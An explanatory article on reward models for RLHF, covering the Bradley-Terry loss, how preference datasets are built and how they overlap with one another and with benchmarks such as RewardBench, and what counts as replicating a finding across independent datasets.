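# Do findings about reward models hold across independently built preference datasets?

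## Reward models, preference datasets and the meaning of replication

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score, meant to predict which responses people prefer. Developers of chatbots and other language models rely on these scores because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But people can often say which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written the ideal answer themselves, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A reward model is trained on many such choices so that it can score responses that no person has judged.

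Developers use these scores mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses and to throw out poor training data. A fault in the reward model can carry over to the finished chatbot, because training pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores too highly.

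Most published findings about reward models rest on one or a few preference datasets. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, noted that developers often train on a few public datasets, which vary widely in subject matter, size and who or what wrote the responses. A finding from one dataset may therefore hold for reward models in general or only for that dataset. To tell which, researchers need new data and must consider carefully what counts as a test.

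### How training turns choices into scores

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label marking which one the judge preferred. A preference dataset is a collection of these pairs, or of ratings that developers turn into pairs. To build a reward model, developers usually copy an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score. They then adjust the whole network until its scores fit the labels.

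"Fit" needs a definition, and nearly everyone takes it from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

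loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen response in a pair scores 1.2 and the rejected one scores 0.4, the margin between them is 0.8. The logistic function converts this margin into a probability of 0.69 for the judge's choice, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the judge had picked the other response, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training on the actual label widens the margin, while the opposite label would narrow it with a gradient slightly more than twice as large. If 69 of every 100 judges choose the higher-scoring response, these updates balance at a margin of 0.8, so under this model the margin reflects how many judges agree as well as which response they prefer.

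The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the same label equally well. Zhao proves more generally that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A raw score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and researchers cannot compare two reward models by their raw scores. They mostly compare accuracy instead, which is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5.

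### How a preference dataset comes about

Building a preference dataset takes six steps, and a different team could reasonably decide each of them differently.

1. Choose prompts. OpenAI's early work on summarisation used posts from Reddit, while its WebGPT project took questions from existing question-answering datasets.
2. Generate responses. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains responses by language models of one family. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains replies by Reddit users, presumably human.
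3. Pair them. If every rejected response is obviously bad, Zhao warns, the reward model may learn coarse habits of format or refusal and miss subtle truthfulness. If the two responses are nearly alike, labels become noisy and expensive.
4. Collect judgments. The label source may be paid annotators, experts, ordinary users or an AI judge. They may pick a winner, mark a strength of preference on a scale, or rank four or more responses at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that people make these judgments under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.
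5. Collapse them. Where several people judged the same pair, some rule (the collapse method) has to turn their verdicts into a single training label, such as a majority vote.
6. Filter. Builders drop duplicates, private information, harmful material or pairs they consider unreliable.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, documented their choices in unusual detail. They started from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better response. They drew 50,000 votes from its records so that each of 20 selected models appeared equally often. They then removed duplicates, personal information and conversations that an automatic moderation tool flagged as harmful, and sampled 16,038 pairs from the rest, with votes from 6,120 people. They leave out ties when they compute accuracy. Another team could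 have produced a different dataset from the same records by keeping the models' natural frequencies and the flagged conversations, or by counting a tie as half a vote each way.

Filtering alone can change results substantially. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of the chat model Zephyr, alpha and beta, which differ only in how their makers filtered one preference dataset, UltraFeedback. Zephyr was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The change in the probability that the language model gives to a response then serves as an implicit score. On safety questions, alpha picked the right response 74.3 per cent of the time and beta 61.0 per cent. On ordinary chat, beta did better, with 95.3 per cent against alpha's 91.6. Lambert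 and colleagues trace the safety gap to the removal of refusals from the data, a cause that readers could not identify from the dataset's name alone.

### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

Scientists use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in conflicting ways. The most useful definitions for preference data come from the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The report defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question, "each of which has obtained its own data". Generalisability is the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations.

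The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computer science, defines the terms differently. According to *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis*, the ACM reserves "replicability" for a different team using independently developed materials. A team that checks its own claim on new data has therefore replicated it under the National Academies' definition but not under the ACM's. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* uses "reproducibility" for agreement with replication studies, which is close to what the National Academies call "replicability". Readers who see "we reproduced the result" in a paper on reward models should therefore check whether the data were new. The National Academies' definitions have the advantage of separating the two terms on that basis.

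For example, a team might train reward models with methods A and B on one dataset, find 72 per cent accuracy for A and 69 for B, and conclude that A gives a more accurate reward model.

A reproduction reruns a team's code on the same data. If the numbers match, the team reported its experiment correctly. The rerun cannot show whether the finding depends on some peculiarity of the dataset, because both runs use the same data.

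To replicate the claim, a researcher must train new reward models with methods A and B on a dataset that other people built, then compare their accuracies. The gap between A and B matters more than the accuracies themselves, which may be 64 and 61, or 85 and 82. The dataset must also contain new data, since public preference datasets sometimes share prompts or responses under different names.

Researchers can also score pairs from the new dataset with the two old reward models, without retraining them. This tests whether those trained models generalise, and the result can differ from that of retraining. Method A might outperform the other method on every dataset it trains on because it fits each one closely, and for the same reason produce models that do badly on other data. The claim that A is the better method would then hold for accuracy on familiar data, but the claim that A's model is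 better would fail on unfamiliar data. Researchers do not always specify which claim they are making.

The National Academies treat replication as a matter of degree, so none of these tests has to give a plain yes or no. They add that some failures to replicate are useful because they reveal an unknown source of variation. With preference data, that source would be a moderator, a feature of the dataset that changes the size or direction of an effect.

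### Held-out splits and shared benchmarks

After retraining, the replicating team has to choose which pairs to test on. One option is a held-out split, which is part of the new dataset not used in training. It has the same prompts, label source and collapse method as the training data, so it measures how well a model has learned that dataset's preferences, including its quirks. The highest achievable accuracy also varies between datasets. Lambert and colleagues put it at 60 to 70 per cent for older held-out sets, because annotators disagree. A reward model that scores 66 per cent on one dataset may therefore be as good as one that scores 80 per cent on a dataset with cleaner labels.

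The alternative is to test every reward model on a shared benchmark, a fixed test set that stays the same whatever data the models were trained on. Lambert and colleagues built the first widely used one, RewardBench. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and avoid being swayed by style. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) includes the pairs that Frick and colleagues drew from Chatbot Arena. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, and about 70 per cent of its prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots.

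| Benchmark | What the reward model must do | What settles the right answer | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two responses in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning (2,985 prompts) | Human checks; known errors such as bugs in code | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the one good response among four, in factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and focus; a sixth domain, ties, has several right answers (1,865 prompts in all) | Varies by domain: AI judges, checking programs, majority votes, manual review | 25% (except ties) |
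| RM-Bench | Pick the correct response over one with a subtle error, with both in three styles, from short to long and formatted | Human checks, code tests, known solutions | 50% |
| PPE | Agree with users' votes; find correct responses among 32 attempts at a problem | The votes; automatic checks of correctness | 50% on pairs |

RewardBench 2 and PPE are still in use, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) relies on both. They measure different things, and a reward model can score high on a benchmark without being useful. Frick and colleagues trained nine language models that differed only in the reward model used, then had Chatbot Arena users vote on the results. The best PPE measures correlated at 0.77 with the users' ranking, while RewardBench correlated negatively with it among these nine strong reward models. The sample is small and covers only one base model and one training algorithm,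 but the result is a reason not to judge reward models by benchmark rank alone.

The best training choice can also depend on whether accuracy is measured on a held-out split or a benchmark. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that, with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, two passes through the MultiPref dataset gave better accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs, while three passes gave better accuracy on RewardBench 2. If one team tests on a held-out split and the next trains on new data and tests on a benchmark, their results may differ solely because of the change of test.

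### Four kinds of finding

What a replication has to vary, and what it has to hold fixed, depends on the finding.

To show that one method is better than another, researchers need to train models with both methods on the same preference pairs and repeat the comparison on several datasets. Comparisons of finished models don't meet this standard. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models did badly on older preference test sets and varied more than reward models with a dedicated scoring layer, while Liu and colleagues found DPO models ahead of their scoring-layer counterparts on RM-Bench. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests were different and the public models that Lambert and colleagues compared differ in training data as well as in method.

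A claim about bias is a claim that reward models learn to favour something irrelevant, such as length. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with one wrong word, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Across their benchmark, a leading reward model of 2024 picked the correct response only 46.6 per cent of the time when the wrong one had the more attractive style, which is worse than guessing. Replications of such a claim can reuse the test pairs, because these isolate the bias, but they need different training data. Testing forty public reward models is therefore not forty replications if many of them were trained on the same few datasets.

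Scaling findings describe how accuracy grows with more pairs or a larger model. A result at one size on a new dataset cannot confirm such a trend, so a replication has to train at several sizes and compare slopes. Shen and colleagues did so on four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, each doubling of the training data added 2.4 to 4.7 per cent to held-out accuracy on average, the largest gain of the four. OpenAI's summarisation team had earlier estimated 1.1 per cent per doubling on its own data. On RewardBench, Shen and colleagues found that more data often did not improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

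Finally, claims that one dataset is better than another are hard to replicate because the dataset is what is being studied, so researchers can't simply replace it. They can instead vary the base model and the test, or rebuild the dataset by the same method with new prompts and judges. Shen and colleagues found UltraFeedback best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, and UltraFeedback also led in chat with smaller base models. These results support the claim that UltraFeedback is best for chat on RewardBench, but they don't show that any dataset is best overall.

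The choice of test can also favour one dataset. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares reward models trained identically on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using a common test set. The design is fair in most respects, but the test prompts and responses came from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, and another reward model supplied the labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) likewise grades the pairs in preference datasets with an existing reward model, which was trained on several other preference datasets. A dataset can score well on such a measure because it resembles the grader's training data.

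## What makes two preference datasets independent

Preference datasets with different names can share many of their sources. For many of them, developers reuse older datasets, have the same AI judge label the data, or collect responses from the same few language models. A quirk in a shared source can then produce the same result in two datasets, and the agreement will look like a replication.

We can call two preference datasets independent in a given part if their builders made that part without drawing on each other's work or a common source. The seven parts that matter are the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, the labellers, the labellers' instructions, the collapse method, the filtering, and the team that built the data. Two datasets can be independent in most of these parts and still share one that determines the result.

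### The seven parts

Shared prompts are the easiest to detect, because a text search finds copies. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of four datasets, and two of them, MultiPref and PersonalLLM, take prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. These two may have few prompts in common, because PersonalLLM's 10,402 prompts were drawn at random from a pool of 37,919 from HH-RLHF, HelpSteer and RewardBench (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024, *PersonalLLM*). They would still have similar subject matter and phrasing.

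The language models that write a dataset's responses matter because reward models learn to recognise them. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 small reward models on different subsets of PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 reward models and absent from the other five, so the researchers could compare how well reward models predicted a user's choice with and without having seen it. The strongest predictor of performance was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models learned to favour the style of certain language models, and they memorised the cases in which a user chose against that style. Two datasets with responses from the same language models could therefore teach reward models to favour the same styles, even if the prompts and judges differ.

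Labellers are shared if both teams hired from the same pool or used the same AI judge. A single dataset can also contain two populations. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from participants with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave, and they did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. (How much the label source changes results is a question for a later section.)

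The instructions given to annotators determine what "preferred" means. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, while MultiPref's annotators judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then gave an overall preference. If two teams both tell their annotators to reward thoroughness, a preference for long answers in both datasets is weak evidence that people in general prefer them.

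One set of judgments can yield several datasets, depending on how the scores are collapsed into preferences and which pairs are filtered out. The audit *When Data is the Algorithm* made pairs from HelpSteer2 by comparing mean scores over the attributes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, compared only the helpfulness scores and dropped ties, leaving 7,221 pairs. A result that holds on both versions holds under two collapse methods, but both versions share the same prompts, responses and annotators.

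Teams carry habits from one dataset to the next that they may never write down, such as which annotation company they trust or which responses they consider broken. This is the vaguest of the seven parts, and researchers can check it only by looking at the author lists.

### The main public datasets

The table below lists the sources of twelve datasets used to train or test reward models. ShareGPT and WildChat, which appear several times, are collections of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

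| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Judgments per pair | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers chatting with a model | Anthropic's models | The same crowdworkers | 1 | About 170,000 pairs |
| SHP | Reddit posts | Reddit comments | Reddit votes | Many votes, merged | About 385,000 pairs |
| UltraFeedback | Public datasets, such as FLAN and TruthfulQA | 17 models | GPT-4 | 1 | Over 60,000 prompts |
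| PKU-SafeRLHF | Mostly safety questions | Llama-family models | People with AI assistance | Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness | About 167,000 pairs (2024 version) |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly ShareGPT | Mainly NVIDIA's models | Paid annotators | 3 to 5 | 10,681 prompts, two responses each |
| HelpSteer3 | ShareGPT and WildChat | Various models | Paid annotators | 3 to 5 | About 40,000 pairs |
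| MultiPref | HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, ShareGPT | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and 3, Tulu 2 | Two crowdworkers and two experts | 4 | 9,413 pairs |
| PRISM | About 1,400 participants | 21 models | The same participants | 1 | 57,900 pairs |
| Community Alignment | Participants | Four per turn, all from one model | The same participants | 1, more for some | 137,000 pairs (English subset) |
| PersonalLLM | HH-RLHF, HelpSteer, RewardBench | 8 models | Ten reward models | 10 | 10,402 prompts, eight responses each |
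| Arena releases | Visitors to Chatbot Arena | Many models | The same visitors | 1 | 33,000 to about 140,000 votes each |
| Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K | Seven earlier datasets | Mostly Llama models | One reward model (73%), people (17%), GPT-4 (10%) | Mostly 1 | 81,973 pairs |

The counts for MultiPref come from Halpern and colleagues, and those for PRISM and Community Alignment from Verhoeven and colleagues. The table gives commonly quoted figures for HH-RLHF, SHP, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer3 and the Arena releases. Most of these datasets exist in several versions, so researchers should check the figures for the version they download.

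Published descriptions of the same dataset can conflict. Halpern and colleagues report 21,000 preference pairs for HelpSteer2 and list WildChat as a source of its prompts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report about 10,000 pairs, with prompts mostly from ShareGPT, and *When Data is the Algorithm* also lists ShareGPT. The larger number is probably a count of responses, since two responses to each of 10,681 prompts make 21,362. PersonalLLM's size also depends on whether one counts prompts or pairs. It has 9,402 training prompts with eight responses each, and eight responses form 28 pairs, which gives the 263,256 pairs that Halpern and colleagues report. These pairs provide much less evidence than 263,256 independent comparisons would, because each response appears in seven of them.

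### Hidden links

The most obvious link between preference datasets is that some are compiled from others. Skywork-80K combines HelpSteer2, OffsetBias (pairs that GPT-4 labelled, meant to counter biases such as a preference for length), WildGuardMix (a safety dataset) and four sets from a project called Magpie. Magpie gives a chat model only the opening of a conversation, so the model generates a user's question and then answers it. A reward model called ArmoRM scored five answers to each question, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected responses. The Magpie sets supply 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs, so training a reward model on Skywork-80K largely means training it to imitate ArmoRM.

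The filtering adds further dependence. Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept the top 30 per cent of Magpie's mathematics and coding pairs by average ArmoRM score and the top 10 per cent of the rest, so mathematics makes up half of the Magpie portion. They also manually lowered the scores of pairs from two of the weaker Llama models, because ArmoRM had rated the weakest model's answers above those of stronger ones. They labelled WildGuardMix pairs by rule, preferring refusal for harmful requests and compliance for harmless ones. They then kept only those adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their own reward model already ranked correctly, so high accuracy on held-out pairs from this portion partly reflects how the pairs were selected.

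Preference 700K, an older compilation, combines eight datasets: HH-RLHF, SHP, HelpSteer, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback, UltraInteract, Capybara and Orca. Unified-Feedback also includes HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, along with early Arena votes. A finding that holds on UltraFeedback and on either compilation has therefore been tested twice on some of the same data.

Two preference datasets with different prompts and responses are still not very independent if the same judge labelled both. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and OffsetBias, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together supplied more than half the labels in Preference 700K. Any bias specific to GPT-4 could therefore appear as a regularity across all three datasets.

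Successive releases by one team are also linked. HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 all come from NVIDIA, and every Arena release depends on people who choose to visit one website. Nathan Lambert and Valentina Pyatkin, who led the RewardBench paper, also co-wrote the paper that released TuluDPO, a large preference dataset. This overlap doesn't suggest anything improper, but a result that holds on TuluDPO and is then measured on RewardBench has still been tested only on work from one group of researchers.

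The model that researchers start from can link two preference datasets, and this link won't appear in any description of the new dataset. Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 on about 1.5 million public preference pairs and 1.4 million of its own, according to Liu, Zeng and colleagues. Public preference data have therefore already shaped Llama 2's chat version. If researchers start from that version to compare training on an old dataset with training on a new one, the old data may have influenced both results.

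### Overlap with RewardBench

A training set can also share data with the benchmark used for testing. While Liu, Zeng and colleagues were preparing their paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie set seemed to overlap with RewardBench. The cause is uncertain, but the team suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which had generated the set, had been trained on these prompts and was reproducing them.

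Liu, Zeng and colleagues then ran the benchmark team's script on their own data and two other datasets. The script looks for matching sequences of 7 to 13 words.

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match (of 2,985) | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork-80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork-80K, second version | 460 | 445 |

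The second version omits the matching pairs from that one Magpie set. This removed over 90 per cent of the matching training prompts, but 15 per cent of the benchmark's prompts still had a match in the data.

Scores rose slightly after this cleaning, rather than falling as one would expect. The smaller reward model went from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger from 93.8 to 94.3, although the larger model lost 1.5 points on hard chat questions. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. This is probably partly because a matching prompt doesn't reveal the answer, since the training pair may contain different responses and its label may follow a different standard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspect that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences at odds with RewardBench's, but they did not examine the pairs closely enough to confirm it. They also used a validation set to decide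 when to stop the retraining, a step they do not describe for the original runs, so the data may not be the only thing that changed.

The experiment is good evidence that the overlap did not inflate these two models' scores. It is weak evidence about other reward models, and the overlap still matters for replication. If a method does well on RewardBench after training on Preference 700K and again after training on Skywork-80K, both models will have trained on hundreds of the test prompts. RewardBench 2 is a safer test because its prompts are mostly unpublished. PersonalLLM certainly overlaps with RewardBench, since it takes some of its prompts directly from there.

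### An audit of five datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm* (November 2025) is the fullest comparison of public preference datasets. It covers TuluDPO (272,898 pairs), ORPO (44,218), UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs (about 55,000). It used Llama 3.3 70B to label every prompt for task category, difficulty and quality, and a reward model called FsfairX to score both responses in each pair.

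The datasets were more alike in subject matter than their names suggest. Requests for information were the largest category in all but the coding set, from 38 per cent of ORPO to 51 per cent of HelpSteer2. The share of mathematics varied much more, from 3 per cent of HelpSteer2 to 29 per cent of ORPO. More than three-quarters of the prompts were rated good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer2, where 35 per cent were rated average or worse.

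The reward model FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The auditors treat the remaining pairs as probable labelling errors and call FsfairX an independent check, but its training data included UltraFeedback, whose prompts also appear in TuluDPO. Disagreement is also hard to interpret because the two responses in an UltraFeedback pair sometimes have the same score, which makes the choice of winner arbitrary. Skywork's reward model produced similar distributions of score margins on TuluDPO and ORPO, which makes a fault specific to FsfairX less likely.

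There is some direct evidence that the filter is useful. On HelpSteer3, which was not among the five, keeping only the pairs on which FsfairX agreed with the label raised average benchmark scores by 0.72 points for a Llama model and 0.37 for a Qwen model. Keeping only pairs with large margins lowered them by 1.08 and 0.67. These differences are small, and they come from language models that the auditors trained directly with DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

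The auditors also fine-tuned eight language models on each dataset. TuluDPO gave the best average every time, though on one small model it beat UltraFeedback by only 0.18 points. They then filtered all five datasets into a new one, UltraMix, which is 30 per cent smaller than TuluDPO and did better on all eight models. UltraMix should not be counted as a sixth independent dataset, because 81 per cent of it comes from TuluDPO, and the auditors describe their procedure as essentially a filtering of that dataset.

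### How five confirmations become two

Suppose that a team claims method A trains more accurate reward models than method B, and reports these (invented) gains in percentage points.

| Dataset | Gain from method A | Link to UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 3 | Is the dataset itself |
| TuluDPO | 3 | Reuses many of its prompts |
| UltraMix | 4 | Draws on both UltraFeedback and TuluDPO |
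| Preference 700K | 3 | Includes it as one of eight sources |
| PRISM | 1 | None in prompts, labels or team |

Counted strictly, the team's five datasets provide only two independent tests, because the first four all contain UltraFeedback material. Method A gains an average of 3.25 points on those four and 1 point on PRISM. Averaging the two tests gives a gain of 2.1 points, rather than the 2.8 the team would get by averaging all five datasets. The case for method A depends heavily on the single small gain on PRISM.

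The strict count is a little harsh, since most of TuluDPO does not come from UltraFeedback. Statisticians handle partial overlap with an effective number of tests. If the errors of n results all have the same variance and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then averaging the results is as informative as averaging

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four linked datasets and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2, and PRISM brings the total to 2.2. At a correlation of 0.5 the total would be 2.6. Nobody knows the true correlation for preference datasets, so the formula is more useful for showing how quickly linked tests lose value than for producing an exact count.

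The number of independent datasets also depends on the finding being tested. Halpern and colleagues found on four datasets that a group of two to four reward models matched the split among judges better than any single model that always picks one winner. MultiPref shares prompt sources with both PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2, so judged by prompts, the four datasets provide at most three independent tests. But the finding is about disagreement between judges, and the datasets are much more independent in who judged them. Different groups of people judged three of them, and ten reward models judged PersonalLLM. PersonalLLM is still the weakest of the four as evidence about people, because Zollo and colleagues chose all ten models for their high scores on RewardBench and do not claim that the models faithfully imitate human users.

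### Is full independence possible?

Probably no two preference datasets are independent in all seven parts. Language models from a handful of companies write most of the responses, a few collections such as ShareGPT supply many of the prompts, and nearly every starting model was trained on much of the same internet text. Even UltraFeedback and PRISM both contain responses from GPT-4. One could object that, if replication required that much independence, nobody has ever replicated a finding about reward models.

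A part shared by two datasets undermines a replication only if it could have produced the result. Using the same response models is a serious problem for a claim about style, but much less of one for a claim about how annotators' disagreements affect training. Changing everything at once also makes a failed replication hard to interpret, because researchers can't tell whether the new prompts, response models or judges were responsible.

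A study is more informative if it reports what its datasets share and then varies it on purpose. A team can keep a dataset's prompts and responses and collect new labels, or keep the prompts and labellers and generate new responses. *When Data is the Algorithm* includes a test of this kind. Its two main starting models had been fine-tuned on TuluSFT, which comes from the makers of TuluDPO, and this might have given TuluDPO an advantage. But TuluDPO also came first on six other models, including Apertus and SmolLM, whose developers had fine-tuned them on other data. The shared origin is therefore unlikely to explain TuluDPO's lead.

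## Why the same training method can learn different rewards from different datasets

Reward models trained with the same code on two independent datasets will usually give different scores. The judges may have wanted different things, but the datasets may also compare different responses, which can change the scores even if the judges agree completely. Rattana Pukdee, Maria-Florina Balcan and Pradeep Ravikumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, separate these two causes in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their theory helps with replication because it predicts which differences between datasets should matter.

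### Preferences and comparisons

Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of a dataset's examples in which prompt x appears with response y preferred and response y′ rejected. The same pair may also appear with the preference reversed, and P(x, y′, y) is the share of those examples. Pukdee and colleagues derive two quantities from these shares.

The conditional preference distribution is how often y wins when it meets y′:

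ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

The comparison distribution is how often the two meet at all, whichever wins:

P̃(x, {y, y′}) ∝ P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)

Suppose 100 of a dataset's 1,000 comparisons are between the same two answers, and the first answer wins 70 of them. The conditional preference for the first answer is 0.7, and the pair's share of the comparisons is 0.1. A second dataset of the same size might compare these answers only ten times, with the first winning seven. The two datasets then have the same conditional preference for this pair but different comparison distributions.

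Both quantities describe the process that generated the data. Researchers can rarely read either one directly from a real dataset because most pairs of responses appear only once, so a reward model has to estimate the preferences by generalising from similar pairs.

### When one score per response is enough

Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a dataset's preferences exactly if, and only if, some positive function h satisfies

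P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that appears in the data. The score of a response is then log h(x, y).

This condition requires the odds to multiply. If a beats b with odds of 2 to 1, and b beats c with odds of 3 to 1, then a must beat c with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent of the time. If a beats c only 75 per cent of the time, the model is wrong, even though the majority choice in each pair still ranks them a, b, c.

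A builder can guarantee the condition by drawing the preferred and rejected responses independently of each other for each prompt. The score is then

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of drawing y as the preferred and as the rejected response. Imagine a dataset in which a strong language model writes every preferred response and a weak one writes every rejected response. If the strong model gives a particular answer 10 per cent of the time and the weak model gives it 2 per cent of the time, the answer's score is log 5, or 1.6. No judge's opinion enters into this number. It measures only how much likelier the strong model was to write the answer.

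The condition is likely to fail if a builder makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then closely related. It also generally fails under best-of-N sampling, in which a developer generates N responses to a prompt, picks the best and pairs it with another from the same batch. A follow-up paper, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), proves that this problem shrinks as N grows. The condition is hard to check on real text because statistical tests of independence work poorly on data with thousands of dimensions.

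### What training finds when no scores fit

Training still produces scores when the condition fails. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average Bradley-Terry loss equals

constant + Z × E over P̃ of KL( ω(y ≻ y′ | x) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) )

Here Z is a fixed positive number, E means an average, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is zero when the predicted probability equals the true one. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

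If some set of scores fits every pair, all the divergences can be zero at once, so the weights make no difference. Otherwise some errors are unavoidable, and errors on rare pairs add the least to the loss. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an earlier proof that the best Bradley-Terry reward depends on the distribution of responses when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model.

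Suppose response a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 70 per cent of the time. No set of scores can produce this cycle, because a would have to score above b, b above c, and c above a. If all three pairs appear equally often, training gives the three responses equal scores and predicts 50 per cent for every pair instead of 70.

Without the comparisons between a and c, the model fits the other two pairs exactly. It scores a above b by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and b above c by the same amount. The margin between a and c is therefore 1.69, so the model predicts that a beats c with probability 0.84, while the true probability is 0.30. The table shows some cases in between, with b's score fixed at zero.

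| Frequency of a against c, relative to each other pair | Score of a | Score of c | Predicted probability that a beats c (truth 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0.84 |
| One tenth | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0.78 |
| Half | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Three times | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The preferences are the same in every row, but a is the best response in the first row and the worst in the last. A held-out split would not reveal the problem in the first row, because it would also contain no comparisons of a with c. The reward model would reach 70 per cent accuracy on that split, the highest any scores could achieve.

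A cycle does not distort the learned scores if its effects cancel out, as they do when all three pairs are equally common. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by adding cancelling cycles to synthetic preferences that otherwise fitted the Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came about as close to the target with the cycles as without them, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.6 percentage points with the cycles and 2.8 without. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the general case in which all preferences are close to even. Training then keeps the part of the log-odds that score differences can express and discards the cyclic part.

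### Do real preferences break the model?

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every judge is consistent. If one judge ranks three responses a, b, c, another b, c, a, and a third c, a, b, then two judges prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. AI judges can produce cycles too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that researchers usually treat these cycles as noise around a single ordering, but argues that they can come from several competing orderings within one language model.

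The public datasets give little idea of how common cycles are. HelpSteer2 has only two responses to each prompt, and a cycle needs three. UltraFeedback's labels come from numerical ratings, which cannot form a cycle because numbers have an order.

Preferences can also violate the model's assumptions without forming a cycle. Suppose 60 per cent of judges rank three responses a, b, c, and the other 40 per cent rank them b, c, a. Then a beats both b and c 60 per cent of the time, and b always beats c. A reward model trained only on comparisons of a and b scores a higher. Adding c, which no judge ranks first, and training on all three pairs in equal numbers reverses that order, and the model predicts that a beats b only 42 per cent of the time.

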